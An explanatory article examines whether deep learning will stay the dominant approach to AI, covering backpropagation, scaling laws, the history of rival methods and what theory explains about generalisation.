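# Whether deep learning will remain the dominant approach to AI, and the cases for genetic programming and whole-brain emulation

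## What deep learning is and what its dominance means

Deep learning is a method of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains many-layered neural networks on data, usually by gradient descent. It became the leading approach to speech and image recognition in the early 2010s and to language a few years later, and the chatbots and coding agents of 2026 run on it. Researchers disagree about whether it will keep that lead and whether it will be the first method to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Two other approaches also have long histories. Genetic programming searches for a computer program by varying a population of programs and keeping those that score best. Whole-brain emulation would copy a human brain into software, neuron by neuron.

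### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a large calculation made of small, similar steps. Each step, or unit, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, and adds up the products. Most units then apply a nonlinear function to the total, such as one that changes negative totals to zero. Without this function, any stack of layers of units would be equivalent to a single layer. Training changes the weights and usually leaves the rest of the design unchanged.

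A simple network might have two inputs, two units in the middle (A and B) and one output unit, with six weights in all. In this example, the inputs are 1 and 2, and the correct output is 2.5. Unit A has weights 0.5 and 0.25, so its total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. Unit B has weights 1 and −0.25, so its total is 0.5. Neither total is negative, so both pass to the output unit unchanged. The output unit multiplies A's value by 2 and B's by −1, then adds the results to get 1.5. This calculation from inputs to output is called the forward pass. The output is too low by 1, so the squared difference, a common measure of error, is also 1.

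Backpropagation then computes a slope for every weight, the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises. It starts at the output, where the slope of a squared error is twice the difference, or 2 × (1.5 − 2.5) = −2. The negative slope means that a higher output would lower the error. The output weight on A multiplies a value of 1, so its slope is −2 × 1 = −2, and the output weight on B multiplies 0.5, so its slope is −1. Backpropagation then works backward and multiplies the −2 at the output by those same two weights, which gives −2 × 2 = −4 at A and −2 × −1 = 2 at B. Multiplying these by the inputs gives the slopes of the other four weights. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its slope, here 0.01 times the slope.

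| Weight | Old value | Slope | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to A | 0.5 | −4 | 0.54 |
| Second input to A | 0.25 | −8 | 0.33 |
| First input to B | 1 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Second input to B | −0.25 | 4 | −0.29 |
| A to output | 2 | −2 | 2.02 |
| B to output | −1 | −1 | −0.99 |

With the new weights, the output is 2.028 and the error drops from 1 to about 0.22. Real training averages the slopes over a batch of examples before each step and repeats the step many thousands of times.

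A large language model (LLM) is a deep network trained this way on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the error is high wherever it gave a low probability to the token that came next. Most of the networks in that paper were transformers, a design in which the calculation at each token draws on the earlier tokens through a step called attention. After this first stage, developers tune the model to follow instructions and solve tasks, again by adjusting the weights along their slopes.

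### What the slopes cost

Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes about twice as much, since each weight needs one multiplication for its own slope and another to carry the signal down to the layer below. The six-weight network needs 6 multiplications forward and only 8 backward, because nothing has to travel back past the first layer to the inputs. This exception makes little difference in a deep network, where the first layer is a small part of the whole. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the ratio of backward to forward computation is close to 2:1 for ordinary deep networks with large batches, but can range from 1:1 to 3:1 depending on the type of layer, the batch size and the depth. Its measurements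 of real networks also gave 2:1, after the researchers corrected errors in their software's count for the backward pass.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token of text, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Most of the computation therefore goes to finding the slopes. A model with one billion weights and 20 billion tokens of text would need 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The convention was still standard in October 2026, when *Truncate or Not?* (2026) applied it to looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. Each forward loop counts as one unit and each backward loop as two, so eight loops in both directions come to 24 units. Running the backward pass through only four of the eight loops cuts the total to 16.

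Backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights with about as much computation as two forward passes, whatever the size of the network. The obvious way to find a slope without it is to nudge one weight, run the network again and see how the error changes. That takes one extra forward pass per weight, which means six for the network above and a billion for a network with a billion weights. A rival training method has to work without the slopes or find them with less computation.

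### Two parts that can come apart

Deep learning, as defined here, consists of a neural network and the gradient-based training that sets its weights. A rival may replace either or both. Direct feedback alignment keeps the network but replaces ordinary backpropagation, sending the output error straight to every layer through fixed random connections. *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (2022) examines how far networks can grow when trained without the usual backward pass. Engineers also use gradient descent without a neural network, to fit physical models and other formulas.

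Genetic programming in its classic form replaces both the network and gradient descent. It evolves programs, which have no gradient to follow because swapping one instruction for another is a discrete change. Whole-brain emulation keeps something like a network but takes its connection strengths from a brain instead of setting them by training.

The division also helps sort objections. Someone who thinks gradient descent needs far too many examples is objecting to the training, and could still expect neural networks to last for decades.

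### Three senses of dominance

A method can be dominant in the sense that it has the largest share of research and spending, that it gets the best results, or that somebody first builds AGI with it. People often confuse these senses, but a method can be dominant in one and not another. Deep learning had the best results in image recognition before it had most of the field's researchers or funding. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin, while most computer vision researchers were working with other methods.

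Deep learning could also dominate in the first two senses without being the first approach to reach AGI, which is the third sense. Suppose a laboratory completes a working emulation of a skilled human's brain in a year when deep networks still absorb nearly all AI spending and hold the best scores in most fields. Deep learning would keep its share, and perhaps most of its records, but emulation would have reached AGI first. In this sense, a rival's timetable matters as much as its merits. An excellent method that matures ten years too late would not be dominant in the third sense, though it might still take over afterwards.

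OpenAI described its release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). If that were right, deep learning would have permanently won in the third sense, and a later rival could win only in the other two. But OpenAI is selling the model, and a competitor's assessment from the same week suggests otherwise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, then its most capable model, rated it in automated AI research as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". That assessment concerns a different model, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, but it makes the claim hard to treat as settled when AGI is defined as skilled human performance in nearly all cognitive work.

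### What would count as replacement

Some likely successors are hard to classify as either the old method or a new one. The easiest to classify is a sequence model that is not a transformer. Kaplan and colleagues trained some of these for comparison, including LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. If a descendant of that design overtook the transformer, it would be big news for the industry, but it would not replace deep learning, because both parts would still be there. People who predict that LLMs will reach a limit are often predicting this kind of change.

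A network trained by evolution is harder to classify. Evolution strategies, for instance, test random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well, without backpropagation. This keeps the network but replaces gradient-based training. How much that matters depends on which method produced the network's abilities. If gradient descent did nearly all the training and evolution only made a final adjustment, deep learning has gained a tool. If evolution did most of the training, starting from random weights, it has replaced deep learning's training method, though the chips, the network designs and much of the engineering skill would carry over.

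An LLM can also work inside an evolutionary search, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The LLM writes candidate programs, the search keeps those that score best, and the LLM writes new variants of them. This method depends on deep learning even when its output is an ordinary program. It would produce a replacement for deep learning if it found a program that was generally intelligent, contained no neural network, and ran without the LLM. Deep learning would then have helped to build AGI without being part of it, and people could reasonably disagree about whether deep learning had remained dominant. If the search found a better way to train networks, it would strengthen deep learning.

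A spiking network copied from a brain has units and weighted connections, like other neural networks, but its units exchange brief pulses whose timing matters, and its connection strengths come from measurement. The learning took place earlier, over the species' evolution and one person's lifetime. An emulation reproduces the brain's internal causal workings, while a simulation only matches its outward behaviour. If the copy works because it is an emulation, it is an alternative to deep learning, since it replaces both the engineered network and the training. If researchers instead take the wiring as a starting design and use gradient descent to give it its abilities, the result is deep learning with an unusual architecture. If they use gradient descent only to fill in values that nobody could measure, whether the result counts as deep learning depends on how much of its final ability comes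 from those values.

### The methods that led before

Other approaches have held this position and lost it. Symbolic AI, which led from the mid-1950s, represents knowledge as statements and reaches conclusions by applying rules and searching through possible steps. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, was proving theorems of mathematical logic. But the number of possible steps grew explosively with the size of the problem, and everyday knowledge turned out to be very hard to write down. The British and US governments cut funding in the 1970s.

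Expert systems revived the symbolic approach in the 1980s by applying it to narrow tasks. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. One such system, XCON, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Extracting the rules was slow, they needed editing whenever the business changed, and a case slightly outside their scope could produce nonsense. The market for expert systems shrank sharply at the end of the decade, even though no other method had yet produced clearly better results.

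Support vector machines, prominent from the mid-1990s, separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Unlike neural networks, they are mathematically guaranteed to have a single best solution. But people had to design their input features by hand, and training required a lot of computation when there were many examples. After 2012, deep networks, which learn their own features from raw data, performed better.

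Neural networks fell out of favour after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what single-layer networks cannot compute, and again in the 1990s, so a method's decline need not be final. Older methods also survive as components. For example, Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a symbolic program can check each step.

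The companies competing to lead AI at the end of 2026 all use deep learning. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technology blog's list, has Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, Google releasing Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, Alibaba releasing Qwen4-Max on the 16th and OpenAI releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. The lead changes quickly, and the margins are small. In late October, Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* gave Carbon 59 points on a composite index, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. All of these models are deep networks, although the companies publish little about how they build them and part of the evidence is indirect. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes a model of the previous generation as a transformer with a "sparse mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token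 passes through only some of the weights. For Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon's immediate predecessor, the blogger thezvi reports the usual kinds of data and training methods in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 a large language model, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* found no meaningful change in the company's account of training for its successor. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* places reasoning models at the core of the last two years' gains. These are large language models with further training to work through a problem before answering.

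## How faster hardware and larger datasets made deep learning work

A common argument holds that deep learning leads the field because of the resources behind it, more than because of its own merits. It has four premises:

1. The core ideas of deep learning are decades old.
2. Between their invention and their success, the main things that changed were the amounts of computation and data.
3. Deep learning therefore owes its success to computation and data.
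4. Another method with the same resources might do as well.

If all four hold, deep learning's lead is weak evidence against genetic programming or any other rival that never had comparable resources. The historical claims are fairly well supported, but the inference from them to another method is much weaker.

### Ideas that waited for computers

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train networks with several layers, though others had described versions of it in the 1970s. Convolutional networks, which later came to dominate image recognition, also date from the 1980s. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) says a deep network's breakthrough in image recognition came 26 years after the 1986 paper, and credits growing computing power with making it possible.

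The price of computing makes this plausible. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the computation that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, which compounds to a factor of about 38,000 from 1986 to 2012. The 2012 network trained in less than a week. Researchers in the 1980s could have written the program, but at 1986 prices, training it on the same budget would have taken roughly 600 years.

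Researchers also lacked enough training data. Until shortly before 2012, most labelled image datasets held only tens of thousands of pictures, too few for a large network to learn to recognise thousands of kinds of object.

### AlexNet

The ImageNet dataset changed this. It contained over 15 million images from the web in roughly 22,000 categories. People labelled the images through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. An annual contest used 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.2 million images for training and 150,000 for testing. Its main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

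Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, described their 2012 entry in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network, AlexNet, had 60 million weights in eight layers. Five of the layers were convolutional, meaning each slid the same small sets of weights across the whole image and so detected an edge the same way wherever it appeared. The network was too big for the memory of one graphics card, so the researchers split it across two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer cards for video games. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images.

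AlexNet won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on all 15 million ImageNet images. An average of five networks trained only on the contest images had an error of 16.4%, so the extra images explain little of the margin. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points.

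The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, but they used Fisher vectors, which summarise an image's local features by a method that researchers designed. More training images could improve these classifiers but left the method largely unchanged. AlexNet learned its features and its final classification together. Within a year or two, most of the field had switched to deep networks.

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their experiments suggested their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics chips] and bigger datasets to become available". In a 2017 reprint, they blamed the disappointments of the 1980s on too little labelled data and far too little computation, and called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient".

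### Why graphics chips suit neural networks

When a layer processes a batch of examples together, its units' multiplications and additions amount to a single matrix multiplication of a table of weights and a table of inputs. One of AlexNet's layers had 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units, and each batch contained 128 images. A forward pass through that layer computes one total per unit for each image, or 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 totals, and each total takes 4,096 multiplications. No total depends on any other, so a chip can compute thousands of them at once. The backward pass also consists of matrix multiplications.

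A graphics chip has hundreds of simple processors that apply the same instruction to many numbers, because drawing a picture means repeating a calculation for every pixel. An ordinary processor has a few faster cores, which are better at long sequences of varied instructions. Matrix multiplication also requires fewer reads from memory, since the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for all 128 images in a batch.

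*AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a textbook chapter, gives the figures for 2012. Each GTX 580 GPU could perform about 1.6 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second and move 192 gigabytes per second to and from memory. A quad-core processor could perform about 0.2 trillion FLOP per second and move 20 gigabytes per second. Training AlexNet took about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would have kept the quad-core processor busy for over five weeks at its full theoretical speed. Real programs run well below that speed, so each result could have taken months, and researchers could have tried very few designs.

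Graphics chips speed up only methods whose work splits into many identical calculations. A program that takes a different path for each example leaves much of the chip idle. Part of deep learning's advantage may therefore be luck in which chips were available, an effect some researchers call the hardware lottery.

### How error falls with size and data

AlexNet showed that more computation and data could help a network, but not by how much. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect in language models and described it with scaling laws, in which a model's error falls smoothly as its size, data and training computation grow. They advised developers with ten times more computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer.

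Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and reached different advice. They found that size and text should grow at equal rates. Kaplan and colleagues had used mostly smaller models, and had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the training steps over time) for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

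L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra error from having only N weights, and the third is the extra error from training on only D tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

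They tested their advice with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, it needed 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives its error as follows:

- 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 / 4,870 ≈ 0.083.
- 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7 / 2,520 ≈ 0.163.
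- L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

The error is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so an error of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. A perfect predictor would have an error of 1.69, which corresponds to about 18%.

The same formula gives 1.99 for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher used about as much computation as Chinchilla but devoted too much of it to size. In practice, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, by more than seven percentage points on one large exam-style benchmark. That gain came from a better idea of how to allocate the computation.

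The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. Using ten times more weights and ten times more tokens takes a hundred times more computation and lowers the error from 1.94 to about 1.81. This roughly halves the part of the error that training can remove, from 0.25 to 0.12. The formula doesn't predict what a model with a given error will be able to do.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues corrected the constants. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors across data points instead of summing them, and the original paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted both the 20 used for Chinchilla and the results of the original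 paper's other two methods. The new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. It gives Chinchilla an error of about 1.97 and a best ratio of around 20.

Work since then has mostly confirmed the practical advice while changing the mathematics. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the weight counts behind the original analysis were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the best ratio stayed near 20 under all three interpretations. Deliberately multiplying every count by a constant shifted the ratio but kept it steady across budgets, while adding a constant made it drift as budgets grew. *Skaling* (2026) revises the formula so that the effects of size and data interact, as they did in Kaplan's version. On one large set of training runs, this cut the prediction error by about two-thirds for larger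 models and by more than half for longer training, but it made little difference far outside the fitted range.

Developers also no longer treat 20 as a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for minimising error on a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users must also pay for every answer, so it may train a smaller model, which costs less to run, on far more text than the ratio implies.

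### How much computation has grown

Chinchilla, trained ten years after AlexNet, used about 900,000 times as much computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, over 150 million times AlexNet's total. It also estimates that training computation for the most compute-intensive models has recently grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets 2.5-fold.

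Faster chips account for less of the growth in computing power than higher spending does. *From AGI to ASI* attributes a factor of 1.5 a year to cheaper computation and about 2.5 a year to higher spending. Over a decade, these compound to factors of about 58 and 9,500. Cheaper chips made AlexNet possible, but most of the growth since then has come from investors and companies spending more. They spent more because earlier spending had produced results, which complicates the claim that resources came first and success followed.

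### The bitter lesson and its critics

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known general version of the resource argument. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have been the most effective "by a large margin". He argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount available to them will stay the same. With a fixed amount, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, and it does help at first. Then the improvements level off, and a more general method overtakes the program once enough computation becomes available. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

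Two later studies described in the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* offer some support for Sutton's view. A review of 20 years of papers at a leading computer vision conference found that the field had largely followed his principles. In a study of reinforcement learning, general techniques for stabilising gradient-based training did much better than techniques specific to reinforcement learning.

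The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that AI still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved to other tasks such as designing the network. Convolution, for example, builds in the knowledge that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues support him on this point, having chosen a convolutional network because its "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images" made up for data they didn't have. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, argued in another 2019 reply that learning from data works best where data is plentiful, but that problems with little data still need human-built models.

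Vision research since then has supported Sutton's view of convolution. From 2020, transformers without convolutional layers matched or beat convolutional networks when trained on enough images, but did worse when trained on fewer. Built-in knowledge made up for a lack of data, as Welling would expect, but became less useful as the amount of data grew, which is what Sutton would expect.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that can use massive computation. Genetic programming is a form of search, so the essay's argument applies to it as much as to neural networks such as LLMs, provided that evolved programs improve as the search gets more computation.

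### What newer ideas contributed

Backpropagation and convolution are old ideas, but much of what makes a modern network work is newer. Researchers at Google published the transformer a few months before a 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review suggested that AI might be near the end of what backpropagation could offer.

One change was to the function that each unit applies to its total. Older networks often used the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out for large totals. At a total of 3, its slope is only about 0.01, so almost none of the error signal passes back through the unit. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, changes negative totals to zero and has a slope of exactly 1 for every positive total. In a test by Krizhevsky and colleagues, a small network with ReLUs reached a set level of training error six times faster than the same network with the hyperbolic tangent. They wrote that without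 ReLUs, they could not have experimented with networks as large as those in their study.

Residual connections, which became common after 2015, solved a related problem in very deep networks. Backpropagation multiplies the signal at every layer, and if each of 50 layers multiplies it by 0.9, only about half a percent reaches the first layer. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a copy of the signal can travel back through the addition unchanged. Advances like this, along with better hardware and more layers, had cut the error of image networks by another factor of three by 2015.

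The biggest change for language was attention. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and compared how much computation each needed. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Transformers also suit graphics chips because, unlike LSTMs, they can process all the tokens of a text at once during training. The figures above count only FLOP, so they don't include this benefit.

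Other researchers have tried to measure the combined contribution of all new ideas by estimating how quickly the computation needed for a fixed result has fallen. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several of these estimates. Where the original estimate is a halving time, the table converts it to a yearly factor.

| Fixed result | Improvement per year | Uncertainty range |
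|---|---|---|
| Language model error, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Price of a given score on graduate-level science questions, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× |

Some estimates are much higher, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range from 3 to 60 times a year. The estimates depend heavily on which result is held fixed, and error in predicting text may miss improvements that matter to users. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tried to avoid this problem by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They placed model capability and benchmark difficulty on a common scale, so that a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Their estimate of algorithmic progress was higher than earlier ones but broadly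 consistent with them.

On these figures, ideas have contributed a great deal, though less than computation. Anson Ho's earlier 2024 study of 231 language models implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Computation grew about ten-million-fold over a similar period. Because the two factors multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms, and by that measure ideas account for a little over a third of the total.

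Gundlach and colleagues doubt that the gains from new ideas can be neatly separated from the gains from more computation. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of computation, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both have larger effects at larger scales. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of new ideas might have improved efficiency 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

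None of their models had more than 30 million weights, so extrapolating to today's much larger models is a long stretch. They also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. But the pattern would explain why researchers disagree about whether to credit computation or better designs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that computation, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, drove most progress among the leading models, and that technical improvements mattered most for smaller, cheaper ones. If the transformer's advantage appears only with large amounts of computation, the same gain could be credited to either the design or the computation, since each would have achieved much less without the other.

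Deep learning therefore owes its success only partly to computation and data. Both were necessary, and they account for more of the measured progress than any other factor. But deep learning also required designs that could use them, and researchers found several of the most important designs after 2010.

### Whether another method could have done as well

Even if computation and data fully explained deep learning's success, another method would not necessarily have done as well with them. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, teams using older methods had access to the same 1.2 million labelled images as AlexNet, which ran on two graphics cards that an ordinary university group could afford. The huge budgets came later. If resources alone made the difference, the runner-up should have been able to catch up by buying the same cards.

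Faster hardware and larger datasets were not enough on their own, because a method also needs a way to turn extra computation into better results, and many methods lack one. An expert system on a computer a thousand times faster gives the same answers sooner, because its rules have not changed. A search that tries every possible sequence of steps, with ten options at each step, needs ten times as much computation to look one step further, so a thousandfold increase lets it look only three steps further. A standard support vector machine with a nonlinear boundary may have to compare every pair of training examples. For 1.2 million images, that is about 720 billion pairs, and doubling the number of images would quadruple the number of pairs.

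Gradient descent avoids these problems. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of examples, and a larger network gives it more weights to improve. Scaling laws show that performance keeps improving over a very wide range, with diminishing returns. The LSTM uses the same backpropagation, training text and chips as the transformer, but still falls further behind as computation grows. If one neural network can fail to match another with equal resources, there is no reason to assume that an entirely different method would succeed.

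One good reply to the resource argument is that most rivals have never had anything like 10²⁶ FLOP, or the years of engineering that went into tuning transformers. A method can perform poorly at small scale and still improve faster as computation grows. Suppose that deep learning's removable error is proportional to computation to the power −0.09, close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers, and that a rival's is proportional to computation to the power −0.12. If the rival had twice the error at 10¹⁶ FLOP, it would need about ten billion times more computation, or 10²⁶ FLOP, to catch up, and it would look worse in every smaller experiment.

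A supporter of such a rival could make a case for it without using 10²⁶ FLOP, by doing several much smaller runs at different scales and estimating how quickly its error falls. A steeper slope than deep learning's would be a reason to invest more. Without that evidence, a lack of resources explains why a method hasn't been tested at large scale but is no reason to expect it to do well there.

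## What theory explains about deep learning and what it does not

Scaling laws come from fitting curves to finished training runs. With a settled theory of deep learning, researchers could use a network's design, data and training settings to calculate how well it will perform before they train it, and explain why. They could derive the exponents in the Chinchilla formula instead of measuring them, and work out at what scale, if any, the formula breaks down. Nobody can do this yet, and some people conclude that deep learning could hit a limit without warning, or that a better method could easily replace it.

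### Why a network that can fit anything should do badly

A model's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its test error is the share of new examples from the same source that it gets wrong, and the difference between the two is the generalisation gap. A program that stores every training example and guesses on everything else has zero training error but a high test error, so a low training error alone doesn't show that a model will do well on new examples.

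Classical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970, gives conditions under which it does prove something. The main one is that training chooses from a limited set of possible rules. Any single rule, fixed in advance, will probably do about as well on new examples as on a large training set. But if there are enough rules to choose from, some will fit the training set by luck, and training will find them. For M rules and n training examples, a standard result is that with 95% probability no rule has a gap larger than this:

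√((ln M + ln 40) / 2n)

With 1,000 rules and 50,000 examples, the gap is at most about one percentage point. A small image network might have 1.65 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, it has up to 2 to the power of 52.8 million possible settings, a number whose natural logarithm is about 36.6 million. The formula then gives a maximum gap of about 1,900 percentage points, which is useless because no gap can exceed 100. More refined measures of capacity (a model's flexibility in fitting arbitrary data) have a similar problem when a network has far more weights than training examples.

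Statisticians therefore expected test error to follow a U-shaped curve as models grew. A model with too little capacity misses real patterns, while one with too much also fits noise, which is called overfitting. The usual advice was to keep the model small or to use regularisation, which accepts a worse fit to the training data in return for a simpler model. AlexNet had 50 weights for every training image and still won its contest. One possible explanation was that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could represent, so the network's effective capacity is much lower than its number of weights suggests.

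### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this explanation. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks on the result without changing any settings. Nothing about an image could now help to predict its label, so a network could fit the training set only by memorising it. These are the results for a small version of a network called Inception, with about 1.65 million weights:

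| Training labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Random cropping and weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | None | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | None | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorised all 50,000 random labels, and its test error rose to 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Memorising took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true labels. Other networks fitted the random labels with a training accuracy of at least 99.3%. When the researchers replaced the images with random noise, the networks could still fit the training data. On ImageNet, with over a million random labels from 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached a training accuracy of 95.2%. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training set perfectly, and test error climbed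 steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

This rules out the explanation that gradient descent reaches only simple rules, because the same procedure also reached a rule complicated enough to contain 50,000 arbitrary labels. It also rules out explanations based on a guarantee that depends only on the network, the images and the training procedure. Such a guarantee must cover both unregularised runs, since only the labels differ. The gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points with random labels, so the guarantee can't limit the gap to less than that, and it can't explain a gap of only 14 points with true labels. Regularisation doesn't explain the smaller gap either, because turning it off lowered Inception's test accuracy by about three points and the network still got most images right.

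A network that memorises random labels can still learn something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, then on 25,000 different ones. In some set-ups, it learned the second set faster than a network that started from scratch, even when the overall size of the weights was held equal. Its first layer had adapted to the main ways in which small patches of an image vary, which don't depend on the labels. In other set-ups, the first stage slowed later training because the upper layers had become too specialised.

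The classical theorems remain true. They give conditions under which a low training error guarantees a low test error. But a network can do well without that guarantee, and the theorems no longer explain why such a network does well.

### How a perfect fit can be harmless

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as the classical curve predicts. The error peaks around the size at which the model can only just fit every training example, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

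A very small model shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct output is always the sum of two inputs. The first training example has inputs 1 and 1 and output 2. The second has inputs 1 and 1.1, but someone has recorded its output as 2.3 instead of 2.1. A model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results can fit both examples only with weights of −1 and 3. The small recording error has moved the weights far from their correct values of 1 and 1. For new inputs of 1 and 0, the model predicts −1, when the right answer is 1.

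We can now add a third input that is unrelated to the answer and is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. Infinitely many sets of weights fit both examples. Gradient descent starting from zero arrives at the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is about 0.99, 1.01 and 0.20. The third weight absorbs the recording error and leaves the other two almost correct. The larger model fits the faulty example as exactly as the smaller one did, but it predicts 0.99 for inputs of 1, 0 and 0, which is a much smaller error.

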